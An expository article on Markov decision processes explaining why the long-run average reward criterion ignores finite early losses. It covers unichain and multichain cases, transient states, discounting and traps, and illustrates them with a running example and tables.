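# Why the long-run average reward criterion ignores finite early losses

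## Markov decision processes and the long-run average reward

The long-run average reward, or gain, is a score for an agent that acts indefinitely. It is the total reward over the first T steps divided by T, as T grows without limit. The criterion comes from operations research and is now also an objective in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. Lee and Ryu (2026), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, list queueing, inventory management, traffic signals and robotics among its applications. In these applications, steady performance usually matters more than early results. Because the total is divided by an ever-larger T, a one-time loss of any finite size does not change the score, but any permanent change in the reward per step does.

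### The model

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. At each step, an agent in state $s$ picks an action $a$, receives a reward with mean $r(s,a)$, and moves to state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$. The process is called Markov because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The classical results concern finite MDPs, which have finitely many states and actions.

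A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy chooses based only on the current state, so in the same state it acts on day 1,000 as it did on day 1. Over an infinite horizon, some stationary policy without any randomness is optimal for each of the discounted and average criteria, as Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) point out in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. With a known deadline, a stationary policy may no longer be optimal, because the best action can depend on the time left. In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) give the example of a basketball shot from beyond half court, which makes sense only in the last seconds of a game.

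Ronald Howard's 1960 book *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* introduced the long-run average reward criterion to the field. The book grew out of a practical problem, which was to decide which customers Sears, Roebuck should mail its catalogues to. Howard (2002) recalled that the model had about 50 states and one transition per season, and that its reward was the marginal profit minus the cost of the catalogues. He sought the best policy under both a discounted and an average criterion. That policy balanced the immediate return against the effect on later transitions instead of maximising the immediate return alone. The predicted improvement of a few percent was worth several million dollars a year.

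### A running example

An agent starts in state S and makes one decision. After that it has nothing left to choose.

| Action in S | Reward for the action | Next state | Reward per step from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0 | W | 1 |
| Reckless | −1,000,000 | W | 1 |
| Gamble | 10 | W with probability 0.99, B with probability 0.01 | 1 in W, 0 in B |
| Upgrade | −1,000,000 | V | 1.001 |

W is ordinary working order, V is very slightly better working order, and B is broken. Once the process enters one of these three states, it stays there. The million can represent either money or harm done to somebody on the first day without changing the arithmetic. A reduced version keeps only the states S and W and the actions Careful and Reckless.

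### Where a process settles

Once the agent has fixed a stationary policy, the decision process becomes a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities. Some states are transient, meaning that the expected number of visits to them is finite and the process eventually leaves them for good. The others are recurrent, meaning that the process, once it has visited them, keeps returning forever. Recurrent states form classes, which are sets of states that the process cannot leave once inside and within which it can get from any state to any other. Every finite chain has at least one recurrent class.

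In the reduced example, S is transient whichever action the agent takes, and W is a recurrent class by itself. A recurrent class can also contain several states. For example, a machine that alternates forever between working and being repaired has two states, which form one class.

Suppose the operator can run this machine hard or gently, and running it hard makes it fail more often. Every stationary policy still produces exactly one recurrent class, so the MDP is unichain. It would stay unichain even if the machine never failed when run gently, because repair would then be a transient state under the gentle policy. The reduced example is also unichain.

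An MDP is multichain if some stationary policy produces two or more recurrent classes. For example, suppose an agent can stay in its current room or cross to a second one, and can do the same from there. Under the policy "always stay", each room is a recurrent class, so the agent remains where it began, even though it could cross at any time. Theorists therefore also classify MDPs by which states the agent *could* reach. An MDP is communicating if every state can be reached from every other with positive probability under some policy. The two-room MDP is both multichain and communicating.

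Adding a porch that the agent enters through and can never return to makes the MDP weakly communicating, meaning that all its states communicate except some that are transient under every policy. If the floor of one room also has a pit with no ladder, a single step the agent chooses can put everything else out of reach, so the MDP is no longer even weakly communicating.

Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, write that mistakes in a communicating or weakly communicating MDP "can always be undone", because some policy steers the process back. In other MDPs, a policy may trap the process in a poor regime permanently. Their examples are a robot that descends a slope too steep to climb again, and one that takes a risky route and wrecks its components. Dai (2022), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, also uses multichain MDPs to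 model irrecoverable actions.

Here, "undone" means only that the agent can return to the state it was in, without recovering what it lost on the way. The reduced example is weakly communicating, and a Reckless agent reaches W just as a Careful one does, but with a million less.

In the full example, W, V and B are three separate recurrent classes, so the MDP is multichain, and it is not weakly communicating. B is also a trap, meaning a recurrent class with low reward that no policy can escape.

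Many researchers use "multichain" more loosely than these definitions do, for any finite MDP. Dewanto and Gallagher describe both senses, and Lee and Ryu use the loose one when they count every weakly communicating MDP as multichain. Only the strict sense gives information about where a process can settle. It can also be impractical to find out which kind of MDP one has. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that checking whether an MDP is unichain is NP-hard even when every probability is given, so no efficient general method is known.

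### Two ways to score an endless stream of rewards

Total reward, the most obvious score, cannot rank Careful against Reckless. W gives a reward of 1 per step forever, so the total is infinite after either action.

One repair is to shrink later rewards. The discounted value of a policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is

$$v_\gamma^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right],$$

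where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Each later step multiplies the reward by $\gamma$ once more, and the sum stays finite. At $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its face value, and one 1,000 steps away for less than a hundredth of a percent. Dai offers two ways to make sense of the factor. It can express interest, with later earnings converted into today's money. Or it can express the chance that everything stops: if the process ends at each step with probability $1-\gamma$, the expected undiscounted total is exactly the discounted value.

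The other repair is to divide by the elapsed time. The gain is

$$g^\pi(s) = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

For a stationary policy in a finite MDP, this limit always exists, even when the reward does not converge. For example, a process whose reward alternates between 0 and 2 has a gain of 1. A policy is gain-optimal if no other policy has a higher gain from any start state.

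With a single recurrent class there is a second way to compute the gain. Let $d(s)$ be the long-run fraction of time that the process spends in state $s$. Then

$$g = \sum_s d(s)\, r(s),$$

with $r(s)$ the expected reward in $s$ under the policy. The start state has dropped out of the formula, and a transient state has $d(s) = 0$. With several recurrent classes the gain can differ from one start state to another, and no single number need describe the policy. The textbook chapter that gives this formula, LibreTexts' *Markov Chains with Rewards*, follows it with a warning that the transient behaviour of rewards matters as well as the long-run average.

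### Why an average rather than a discounted sum

Sometimes the discount factor describes something real, such as an interest rate or a chance per step that an engine fails whatever the agent does. Dewanto and Gallagher accept this kind of discounting, which they call inherent. They object to artificial discounting, where the designer adds a $\gamma$ to keep the sum finite and its value then determines which behaviour counts as best.

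In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue against discounting in continuing tasks, which have no natural end, such as routing internet packets or controlling the temperature of a data centre. They describe an agent that repeatedly chooses between going left, for an immediate reward of 1, and going right, for a reward of 2 after five steps. If both routes take five steps and the 2 arrives on the fifth, the two choices have equal discounted value when $2\gamma^4 = 1$, at a discount factor of about 0.84. Below that, maximizing discounted reward means always going left, which earns 0.2 per step instead of 0.4. Maximizing average reward means always going right, and requires no discount factor.

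A policy that is optimal under discounting can also fail to complete its task. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026), which calls discounting "a kind of mathematical hack", gives an example with six positions in a row and a goal at the far end. The five steps to the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while idling at the start costs 1 per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total cost is 10 for idling and about 11.4 for the trip, so the optimal policy never reaches the goal. Without discounting, the trip costs 15 and the cost of idling is infinite.

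In any finite MDP, there is a critical value of the discount factor $\gamma$ above which discounted-optimal policies are also gain-optimal (the idea behind Blackwell optimality). But Naik and colleagues point out that this value depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the agent does not know beforehand, and that learning algorithms tend to become unstable as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Dewanto and Gallagher ran a standard learning algorithm on a grid-navigation task and found that higher discount factors slowed learning, while lower ones produced worse policies. The critical value was about 0.83 for that task and different for others. They ask whether it is ethical to run a suboptimal policy "in perpetuity" because somebody picked the wrong criterion.

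Discounting still has advantages, which the same review lists. The theory requires no knowledge of recurrent classes. Each round of the usual calculation multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$, which guarantees convergence, and a shorter effective horizon makes estimates less noisy. The gain has none of these advantages automatically, and in a multichain MDP it can even jump when the policy changes by a tiny amount.

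The boldest claim by Naik and colleagues is the one in their title. When the states are too many to list, an agent must use a compressed policy, such as a neural network, that cannot represent every possible behaviour. Among the policies it can represent, one may have the higher discounted value in some states and another in the rest, and then neither is best. To rank them one has to weight the states. If the weights are the long-run fractions of time $d(s)$, the discount factor stops mattering, because

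$$\sum_s d(s)\, v_\gamma(s) = \frac{g}{1-\gamma},$$

and the policy that maximises the weighted value is the one that maximises the gain.

This is a good argument for the average reward in a unichain MDP, but the title overstates it. If a designer weights the states by how likely the agent is to start in each, the discounted value is a well-defined objective. The average reward also requires these weights when there are several recurrent classes, because one policy may have the higher gain from one start state and a different policy from another. Lee and Ryu work in that setting and weight the start states.

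Naik and colleagues' main objection to start-state weighting is that it gives "undue importance to the early part of an agent's lifetime". They argue that the agent may never see its start states again, so those states deserve no special treatment. That is hard to dispute for a data centre's thermostat. The argument is also strongest in the setting where Dewanto and Gallagher make it, MDPs in which every policy keeps revisiting every state and nothing happens only once. In the running example, however, the agent passes through S only once, and Careful and Reckless differ only there.

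## One recurrent class: why early losses vanish

Careful and Reckless differ only in their first reward, which is 0 for Careful and −1,000,000 for Reckless. They have the same gain, and they would for any finite first loss.

### Dividing a fixed loss by a growing number

Take two streams of rewards, $r_0, r_1, \dots$ and $r'_0, r'_1, \dots$. Suppose the second falls short of the first by at most $L$ per step on $N$ early steps and matches it on all the others. The total shortfall can then never exceed $NL$, however long the streams run. Over the first $T$ steps,

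$$0 \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t \;-\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r'_t \;\le\; \frac{NL}{T}.$$

$N$ and $L$ stay fixed while $T$ grows, so the right-hand side tends to 0. If the first stream has a long-run average, the second has the same one.

For Reckless, $N = 1$ and $L = 1{,}000{,}000$:

| Steps so far | Careful, average | Reckless, average | Gap per step | Gap in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
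| 1,000 | 0.999 | −999.001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10⁶ | 0.999999 | −0.000001 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 10⁹ | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

The Reckless agent needs a million steps in W just to bring its total back to zero. Its gain is 1 all the same.

Any fixed loss becomes negligible once the horizon $T$ is long enough, although at any fixed horizon a large enough loss still dominates the average. A loss of 10¹² lowers the average by 1,000 per step at $T = 10^9$, and its effect does not fall to 0.001 per step until $T = 10^{15}$. Taking the limit means fixing the loss and then letting $T$ grow without bound, so no finite loss affects the result. Grand-Clément and Petrik write that the average return "ignores any return gathered in finite time".

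Early losses also vanish when the length of the early phase is unknown. Suppose the agent gets stuck in S, loses 1,000 per step there, and leaves with probability 0.001 at each step. No fixed $N$ bounds every possible wait, but the expected wait is 1,000 steps. The expected loss is therefore again a million, and the expected average over $T$ steps falls by at most a million divided by $T$.

### Why a transient state has zero weight

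The same result follows from the structure of the Markov chain. Let $P$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under a stationary policy. The entry of $P^t$ in row $s$ and column $s'$ is the probability that a process started in $s$ is in $s'$ after $t$ steps. With $r$ as the vector of expected rewards, the expected average over $T$ steps is

$$\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} P^t\right) r.$$

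The matrix in brackets holds the expected fraction of time spent in each state. As $T$ grows, it converges to a limiting matrix $P^*$, which gives the standard formula $g = P^* r$ that Yu and Heidt use. For many chains, $P^t$ converges even without averaging. But for the machine that alternates forever between working and being repaired, $P^t$ switches between two matrices, while the averages converge to one half for each state.

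A transient state has a finite expected number of visits. Divided by $T$, that number tends to 0, so every transient state has a column of zeros in $P^*$. In the reduced example, with S first and W second,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} P^t = \begin{pmatrix} 1/T & 1 - 1/T \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The $1/T$ in the corner is the first day's entire weight in the average over $T$ days. It multiplies a reward of −1,000,000 for Reckless and 0 for Careful. As $T$ grows, the weight goes to 0, so the first day's reward does not affect the long-run average in either case.

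The two rows of the limit are equal, as the rows always are when there is a single recurrent class. Each row is $d$, the long-run fractions of time in the earlier formula for the gain. This is the stationary distribution, the only distribution over states that stays the same after another step ($dP = d$). *Regret Analysis of Average-Reward Unichain MDPs via an Actor-Critic Approach* (2025) notes that it is well defined even with transient states present. The equation also explains the zeros, because probability moves from the transient states into the recurrent class and never returns, so the distribution can stay the same only if the transient states have zero probability.

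*Persistent-Transient Policy Evaluation for Markov Chains via Minimal Peripheral Quotients* (2026) makes this distinction when evaluating a fixed policy. One part of the evaluation describes the regime that persists at long horizons, and the other describes the finite effect of the path that led there, which the gain excludes.

### One class per policy, but not always the same one

Even in a unichain MDP, different policies can have different recurrent classes. A state can therefore have zero weight under one policy and a large weight under another.

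The operator in the earlier example can run the machine gently or hard. Under the gentle policy, the machine earns 1 per step and never fails. Under the hard policy, it earns 1.5 per working step but fails after one working step in four, and a repair takes one step with a reward of −2. The machine then spends 80 percent of its time working and 20 percent in repair, so the hard policy's gain is $0.8 \times 1.5 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0.8$, compared with 1 for the gentle policy.

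If a repair costs 2 million instead of 2, the hard policy's gain drops to about −400,000. The gentle policy's gain stays at 1, even if the machine was broken at the start and the operator had to pay for one repair. So an expensive state can lower the gain a lot, provided the policy keeps returning to it.

In a unichain MDP, the recurrent classes of any two stationary policies share at least one state. If they shared none, a third policy could copy the first policy inside one class and the second policy inside the other. That policy would have two recurrent classes, so the MDP would not be unichain. W, V and B in the full example are separate in this way, so the first action there can change the gain by determining where the process ends up.

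### Underselectivity

In the reduced example, every policy is gain-optimal, including Reckless, so an algorithm that searches for a gain-optimal policy can correctly return either action. Lewis and Puterman, in *Bias Optimality*, call the gain "underselective" because several policies can be optimal and the criterion gives no way to choose among them. The complaint is common in the field. *Bias and Overtaking Optimality for Continuous-Time Jump Markov Decision Processes* calls the criterion "extremely underselective".

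Lewis and Puterman illustrate the point with a two-state example. In the first state, the agent chooses between a reward of 100 and a reward of 1. Either choice leads to the second state, which gives a reward of 1 per step forever. Both policies have a gain of 1, although, as they say, any rational decision-maker would take the 100.

Lewis and Puterman's other example is a warehouse whose manager reorders when stock falls below one level and fills up to a higher one. Many pairs of levels may give the same optimal long-run cost. They add that the manager could follow any ordering policy for any finite time, switch to an optimal one afterwards, and still achieve the optimal average cost. Even ten years of empty shelves would not change that average. This assumes that the warehouse can recover, since no later policy could restore the average if the opening years bankrupted the firm.

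Tasks that end are the extreme case. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that researchers commonly model such a task as an endless one by adding a final state that gives a reward of 0 forever. Everything before that state is then transient, and the gain is 0 for every policy that reaches it. For example, a robot that delivers a parcel and one that drops it have the same gain if both reach the final state.

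In MDPs at the other extreme, every policy keeps revisiting every state. Dewanto and Gallagher write that the gain is fully selective there because no state is transient, but this is slightly too strong, since policies with the same gain can still differ in expected total reward. Suppose a machine can earn 2 per working step and need a one-step repair after each of them, or earn 1.5 and need a repair after half of them, with a reward of 0 during repair. Both policies have a gain of 1 and visit both states forever. When the machine starts in working order, the expected total over $T$ steps exceeds $T$ by one half on average under the first policy and by one third under the second. The gain does not reflect this small difference of one sixth.

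Ties in gain are also fragile. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, find gain optimality "often too asymptotic" and illustrate this with two policies. One has a long-run reward of 2 per step and collects an immediate reward of 3 from one of the states. The other has a long-run reward of $2 + \theta$ but earns less at the start. At $\theta = 0$ the two tie on gain, and the immediate reward is a good reason to prefer the first. At any positive $\theta$, however small, the second has the higher gain and the immediate reward no longer matters. The criterion is therefore more than underselective, because it ignores early losses even when the policies differ slightly in gain.

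### Disasters that recur and disasters that thin out

Losses that keep recurring do lower the long-run average. If an agent in W loses a million once every million steps, its average reward falls by 1 per step, which reduces the gain to 0. The result is the same if the losses occur at random with probability one in a million per step. If the loss occurs once per billion steps, it lowers the average reward by 0.001 per step, and this reduction does not shrink as the horizon grows.

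In a finite MDP, if a stationary policy causes disasters in a recurrent state, they occur with a fixed long-run frequency and lower the gain. If it causes them only in transient states, their expected number is finite and the gain is unaffected. These are the only two cases for a stationary policy, but a policy whose actions depend on the time step can also cause disasters forever at a falling rate.

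Suppose an agent in W causes a disaster at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, losing a million in reward each time. By step 10⁶ it has caused 20 disasters, an average loss of 20 per step. By step 10⁹ it has caused 30, and the average loss is 0.03. By step 10¹² it has caused 40, and the average loss is 0.00004. The number of disasters and the total loss grow without limit, but the average loss tends to zero, so the gain is still 1, the same as for an agent that never causes a disaster.

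Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, prove a general version using an MDP with one state and two actions, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0. They choose checkpoints $T_1, T_2, \dots$, each at least twice the previous one. In each interval, the policy plays the good action for most of the steps and then the bad action until its total count reaches $T_n/n$, rounded down, at the $n$-th checkpoint. The fraction of bad actions is at most $1/n$ at that checkpoint and tends to 0, so the policy has the optimal gain even though the number of bad actions tends to infinity. If the checkpoints start at 1 and double exactly, the 31st comes at about a billion steps, after about 35 million bad actions.

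Wang and Si can make the accumulated loss outgrow any bound that rises more slowly than $T$ by spacing the checkpoints further apart. Gain optimality alone therefore sets no ceiling on a policy's total loss. It guarantees that the loss will become a vanishing share of the elapsed time, but not how soon that share will be small. Agents that learn while they act often have losses of this kind because they keep experimenting at a decreasing rate.

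The same proposition shows that, in a finite MDP with known transition probabilities, no policy's expected total reward can exceed the optimal gain times $T$ by more than a fixed constant, however much history the policy uses and however large $T$ is. A gain-optimal policy's expected total can still fall below the optimal gain times $T$ by an amount that grows without limit.

### Where finite states and bounded rewards come in

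The bound $NL/T$ holds for any two streams of rewards, as long as $N$ and $L$ are fixed numbers. In a finite MDP, the model determines both. Finitely many states and actions have finitely many mean rewards, so the expected loss in a single step has a maximum.

If losses are unbounded, disasters can raise the long-run average even as they become rarer. Suppose the disaster at step $2^k$ causes a loss of $2^k$. The average loss per step is about 2 just after each disaster and about 1 just before the next. It swings between these values forever because the losses grow as fast as the disasters become rarer.

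Researchers often assume rewards between 0 and 1, as *Regret Analysis of Average-Reward Unichain MDPs via an Actor-Critic Approach* does. Rescaling the running example to that range shrinks the difference between working order and broken from 1 to about a millionth, but the order of the gains does not change. Rewards in [0, 1] do not imply that all the losses are mild, because the range has no absolute meaning.

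The separate assumption that there are finitely many states guarantees that the process has a recurrent class and that the expected time before reaching one is finite. Consider a process that moves from state 0 to state 1 to state 2 and so on forever, with a reward of 1 in each. It visits every state once, so every state is transient and has a long-run weight of zero. The weights add up to 0 instead of 1, and the formula would give a gain of 0 even though the average reward is 1. The process never settles into a recurrent class, so there is no point at which an early phase ends.

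With infinitely many states, a policy can maximise the discounted total for every discount factor close enough to 1 and still not be optimal on average, even when the rewards are bounded. Flynn (1974) gave an example.

### Is it a defect?

Control engineers Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes*, consider gain-optimal policies "arguably not highly suitable in practice" because averaging "makes the transients of the system irrelevant". As a result, they say, the optimal policy is not unique, and the criterion ignores short-term costs, contrary to the economic principle that a benefit today is usually worth more than the same benefit later. They hold that discounting deals with both problems.

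In the paper's example, the owner of an energy store can buy power at a price of 2 and sell it at 1. The owner can also sell some of whatever charge the store starts with for a one-time income. That income counts toward a discounted total but doesn't change the long-run average.

The usual reply is that ignoring early losses is the intended behaviour for a system meant to run indefinitely. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) calls it "questionable" to prioritise states and actions by when they occur if the horizon is truly infinite. It cites Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, as arguing that average reward should be the default criterion. Machado's lecture slides for a University of Alberta course describe the setting as one in which "the agent cares about all rewards equally". The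 slides add that an early decision has only a temporary effect if the process can always get from any state to any other.

How good the reply is depends partly on how long the system runs. Reinhardt and colleagues consider a process with one decision per hour and a lifetime of 20 years, or 175,200 steps. Averaged over that lifetime, the Reckless agent's first loss is 5.7 per step, nearly six times the reward from W. For the average loss to fall to 0.001 per step, the process would have to run for a billion steps, which would take about 114,000 years. A network router that makes a thousand decisions per second takes a billion steps in under twelve days. The quality of the approximation depends on how the loss, measured in steps of ordinary reward, compares with the number of steps the system will take. If a bad start loses the router a few thousand packets, the limit is an excellent approximation.

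The early loss vanishes only because the process never returns to the start, and a common technical device removes that assumption. The average reward is awkward to work with when the MDP is not unichain, and *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* mentions the remedy of giving every state a small probability of returning to the start. In the reduced example, this makes S recurrent. With a return probability of one in a million per step, S has a weight of one in a million, so the gain of Careful is 0.999999 and that of Reckless is −0.000001. These are exactly the averages after a million steps in the table above. A designer who adds the device for mathematical convenience therefore also puts the early loss back into the objective, with a weight that depends on the return probability.

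The appeal to equal treatment is the weakest part of the reply. Harm on the first day can reasonably count the same as equal harm on day 1,000, but the total over $T$ steps already weights all days equally, and Careful is ahead by a million in that total at every $T$. The million drops out of the gain because averaging gives each day a weight of $1/T$, which goes to zero in the limit. Treating all days equally doesn't justify taking that limit.

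## Several recurrent classes: how the gain depends on where the process settles

In the full running example, the agent's first action leads to W, V or B, where it stays forever and receives a reward of 1, 1.001 or 0 per step, respectively. As with one class, the rewards it collects before settling do not affect the gain. Its early steps affect the gain only through the probability of settling in each class.

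### Weighting each class by the chance of ending there

Suppose a stationary policy has recurrent classes $C_1, \dots, C_m$. Once the process enters $C_i$, it behaves like a chain with a single class, so the earlier formula gives its average reward $g_i$, whichever state it entered through. From a transient state $s$, the process takes a finite expected number of steps to enter one of the classes, which it then never leaves. Let $q_i(s)$ be the probability that this class is $C_i$, so that $\sum_i q_i(s) = 1$.

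The expected total before entry is finite, so it drops out of the average, and after entry into $C_i$ the average tends to $g_i$. Therefore

$$g(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i(s)\, g_i.$$

Wang and Atia (2026), in *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, call this an "absorption-weighted average of recurrent-class rewards".

The probabilities $q_i$ come from the transition matrix, in a block form that Lee and Ryu use. Let $Q$ hold the transition probabilities among the transient states, and let $u_i$ hold each transient state's probability of stepping directly into $C_i$. Then

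$$q_i = (I - Q)^{-1} u_i, \qquad (I-Q)^{-1} = I + Q + Q^2 + \cdots.$$

The entries of the inverse matrix are the expected numbers of visits to each transient state, and $u_i$ contains the probabilities of entering $C_i$ from each of those states in one step. Suppose the agent stays in S with probability 0.9 at each step, moves to W with probability 0.099 and moves to B with probability 0.001. It spends 10 steps in S on average, so its chance of ending in W is 10 × 0.099 = 0.99, the same as when the gamble resolves at once.

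For the four actions in the running example, the formula gives:

| Action in S | Where the process ends | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | W for certain | 1 |
| Reckless | W for certain | 1 |
| Gamble | W with probability 0.99, B with probability 0.01 | 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99 |
| Upgrade | V for certain | 1.001 |

The last column does not include the payment of 10 or the loss of 1,000,000. Upgrade is the only gain-optimal action, although its total takes a billion steps in V to match Careful's. Gamble ranks last, although its expected total exceeds Careful's for the first thousand steps.

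No finite one-time reward would raise Gamble above Careful. Even with a reward of a trillion and only a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to B, Gamble's gain would still be below 1. Wang and Atia include a similar reward in one of their test problems. A risky action gives an immediate reward of 10, then leads with equal probability to a state that gives 5 per step forever or one that gives −2. The initial 10 has no effect on the action's gain, which is 1.5.

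An error in the probabilities, on the other hand, changes the gain directly. If the chance of breaking is 2 percent instead of 1, Gamble's gain is 0.98. In another of Wang and Atia's problems, each of two actions leads immediately either to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever or to one that gives 0. The safe action reaches the first state with probability 0.4. For the risky action, the planner knows only that this probability lies between 0.1 and 0.9. A planner who assumes the midpoint takes the risky action and expects a gain of 0.5, but the true gain could be as low as 0.1. A planner who maximises the worst-case gain takes the safe action and gets 0.4.

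### Why one optimality equation no longer suffices

Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs*, divide the search for a gain-optimal policy into two problems: steering towards the best region, and performing well once inside it. Each problem has its own equation. Let $g^*(s)$ be the best gain that any policy can achieve from $s$. In the form that Yu and Heidt give, the first equation is

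$$g^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, g^*(s').$$

The best gain from the current state equals the best expected gain from the next one. Write $A^*(s)$ for the set of actions that attain this maximum. The second equation compares only those actions:

$$g^*(s) + h(s) = \max_{a \in A^*(s)} \Big\{ r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s') \Big\}.$$

Here $h(s)$ is a finite number, closely related to the bias, that measures how good a starting point $s$ is apart from its gain.

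In S, the expected next gains are 1 for Careful and Reckless, 0.99 for Gamble and 1.001 for Upgrade. Only Upgrade attains the maximum, so its loss of a million doesn't affect the choice. If a second route to V lost half a million, both routes would attain the maximum in the first equation, and the second equation would select the one with the smaller loss.

Iki, Horiguchi and Kurano point out in *A structured pattern matrix algorithm for multichain Markov decision processes* that a single equation is enough in a unichain or communicating MDP. The best gain is then the same number $g$ in every state, so every action attains the maximum in the first equation and only the second is needed.

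In the running example, the second equation has no solution if $g$ is the same number in every state. In W it becomes $g + h(W) = 1 + h(W)$, which requires $g = 1$, and in B it becomes $g + h(B) = 0 + h(B)$, which requires $g = 0$.

Suppose instead that $g$ may differ between states, but that the second equation still compares all the actions. It then gives the right gains in W, V and B and leaves $h$ free in all three. In S it becomes

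$$g(S) + h(S) = \max\{\,h(W),\; -10^6 + h(W),\; 10 + 0.99\,h(W) + 0.01\,h(B),\; -10^6 + h(V)\,\}.$$

Any value of $g(S)$, even 57, satisfies this equation with a suitable $h(S)$. If $h$ is 0 in W, V and B, the largest term is 10, and the maximizing action is Gamble, the worst of the four. The first equation alone does not determine the gain either. It contains no rewards, so a gain of 5 in every state satisfies it. Together, the two equations do determine the gain. The second gives the gain within each class, and the first then gives the gain in S from those values.

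The order of the two comparisons follows from the length of the horizon. Wang and Atia consider a value of the form $t\,g(s') + h(s')$ for the next state, where $t$ is the number of steps remaining. When $t$ is large enough, any fixed difference in $g$ outweighs any finite difference in rewards and $h$. For Upgrade against Careful, this takes a billion steps. The equations give the ranking that holds beyond that point, whether or not the system will run that long.

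A policy that attains both maxima in every state is gain-optimal, but a gain-optimal policy need not attain both. In the reduced example, Reckless has the best possible gain of 1 but does not attain the maximum in the second equation, which Careful attains.

Iki and colleagues give an example with eight states. Two regions, which the agent can never leave once it enters, have best gains of 11.333 and 9.714. In two other states, the agent can either remain there forever, for a gain of 10.667, or leave. The optimal policy leaves, and its gain from there is about 10.794, which corresponds to a two-in-three chance of ending in the better region and a one-in-three chance of ending in the worse. A gain-optimal agent therefore gives up a certain gain of 10.667 for a higher expected gain, even though it may end up with only 9.714.

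### Stuck because of the policy, or stuck for good

If the first of the two rooms gives a reward of 1 per step and the second gives 0, the policy "always stay" has a gain of 1 from the first room and 0 from the second. But the agent can cross between the rooms at any time, so the best gain is 1 from both, because an agent in the second room can cross once and then stay. Likewise, in every weakly communicating MDP, a bad policy can leave the process in a poor class indefinitely, and a better policy can get it out. In B, by contrast, the best gain is 0, so changing the policy doesn't help.

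This is why the weakly communicating condition matters more for the gain than the unichain condition. Tsitsiklis (2007), in *NP-Hardness of checking the unichain condition in average cost MDPs*, calls it weak accessibility and shows that, without it, the best gain can be equal everywhere only by numerical coincidence. If the condition fails, there are two states that can each be recurrent under some policy, but the second cannot be reached from the first. If the second state has a sufficiently high reward and all the others have a low one, the best gain is higher for an agent that starts in the second state than for one that starts in the first. Small changes to the rewards do not remove this difference. W, V and B could have the same gain if their rewards happened to be equal, but any slight change in one of the three rewards would make their gains differ.

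Zurek and Chen also measure how much an action lowers the best gain still achievable. They call an action gain-dropping if the expected best gain from the next state is lower than the best gain from the current one. In S, Gamble lowers the best gain by 0.011 in expectation, and Careful and Reckless each lower it by 0.001 because they give up the chance to reach V. A policy's shortfall from the best gain is the expected sum of these drops, plus any shortfall inside the class where it settles.

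Every gain-dropping action has some chance of leading to a state from which no policy is certain to return. In a finite MDP, the expected number of times any policy takes such actions is finite. They therefore happen only in the transient part of the process, where rewards do not affect the gain. These actions can still affect the gain by closing off options.

### The jump when a trap becomes escapable

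Now let B be repairable. At each step in B, the process returns to W with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise stays. If $\varepsilon$ is above 0, B is transient, and an agent that gambles ends up in W whatever the gamble's outcome, so its gain is 1. At $\varepsilon = 0$, the gain drops to 0.99.

A breakdown lasts $1/\varepsilon$ steps on average. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$ that is a billion steps, and Gamble has exactly the same gain as Careful, which never risks a breakdown at all. The averages over a finite number of steps show no such jump:

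| Chance of repair per step | Expected average over 10⁶ steps | Over 10⁹ steps | Over 10¹² steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.994 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.990 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.994 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.99 |

In each finite column, the figures approach the bottom row smoothly as the chance of repair shrinks, but in the last column they jump. The gain is the limit as the number of steps goes to infinity with $\varepsilon$ fixed, so every breakdown that can end has ended, however slow the repair. For a system that will run for a billion steps, a repair chance of 10⁻¹² is practically the same as no repair at all, yet breakdowns leave the gain unchanged in the first case and permanently lower it by 1 percent in the second.

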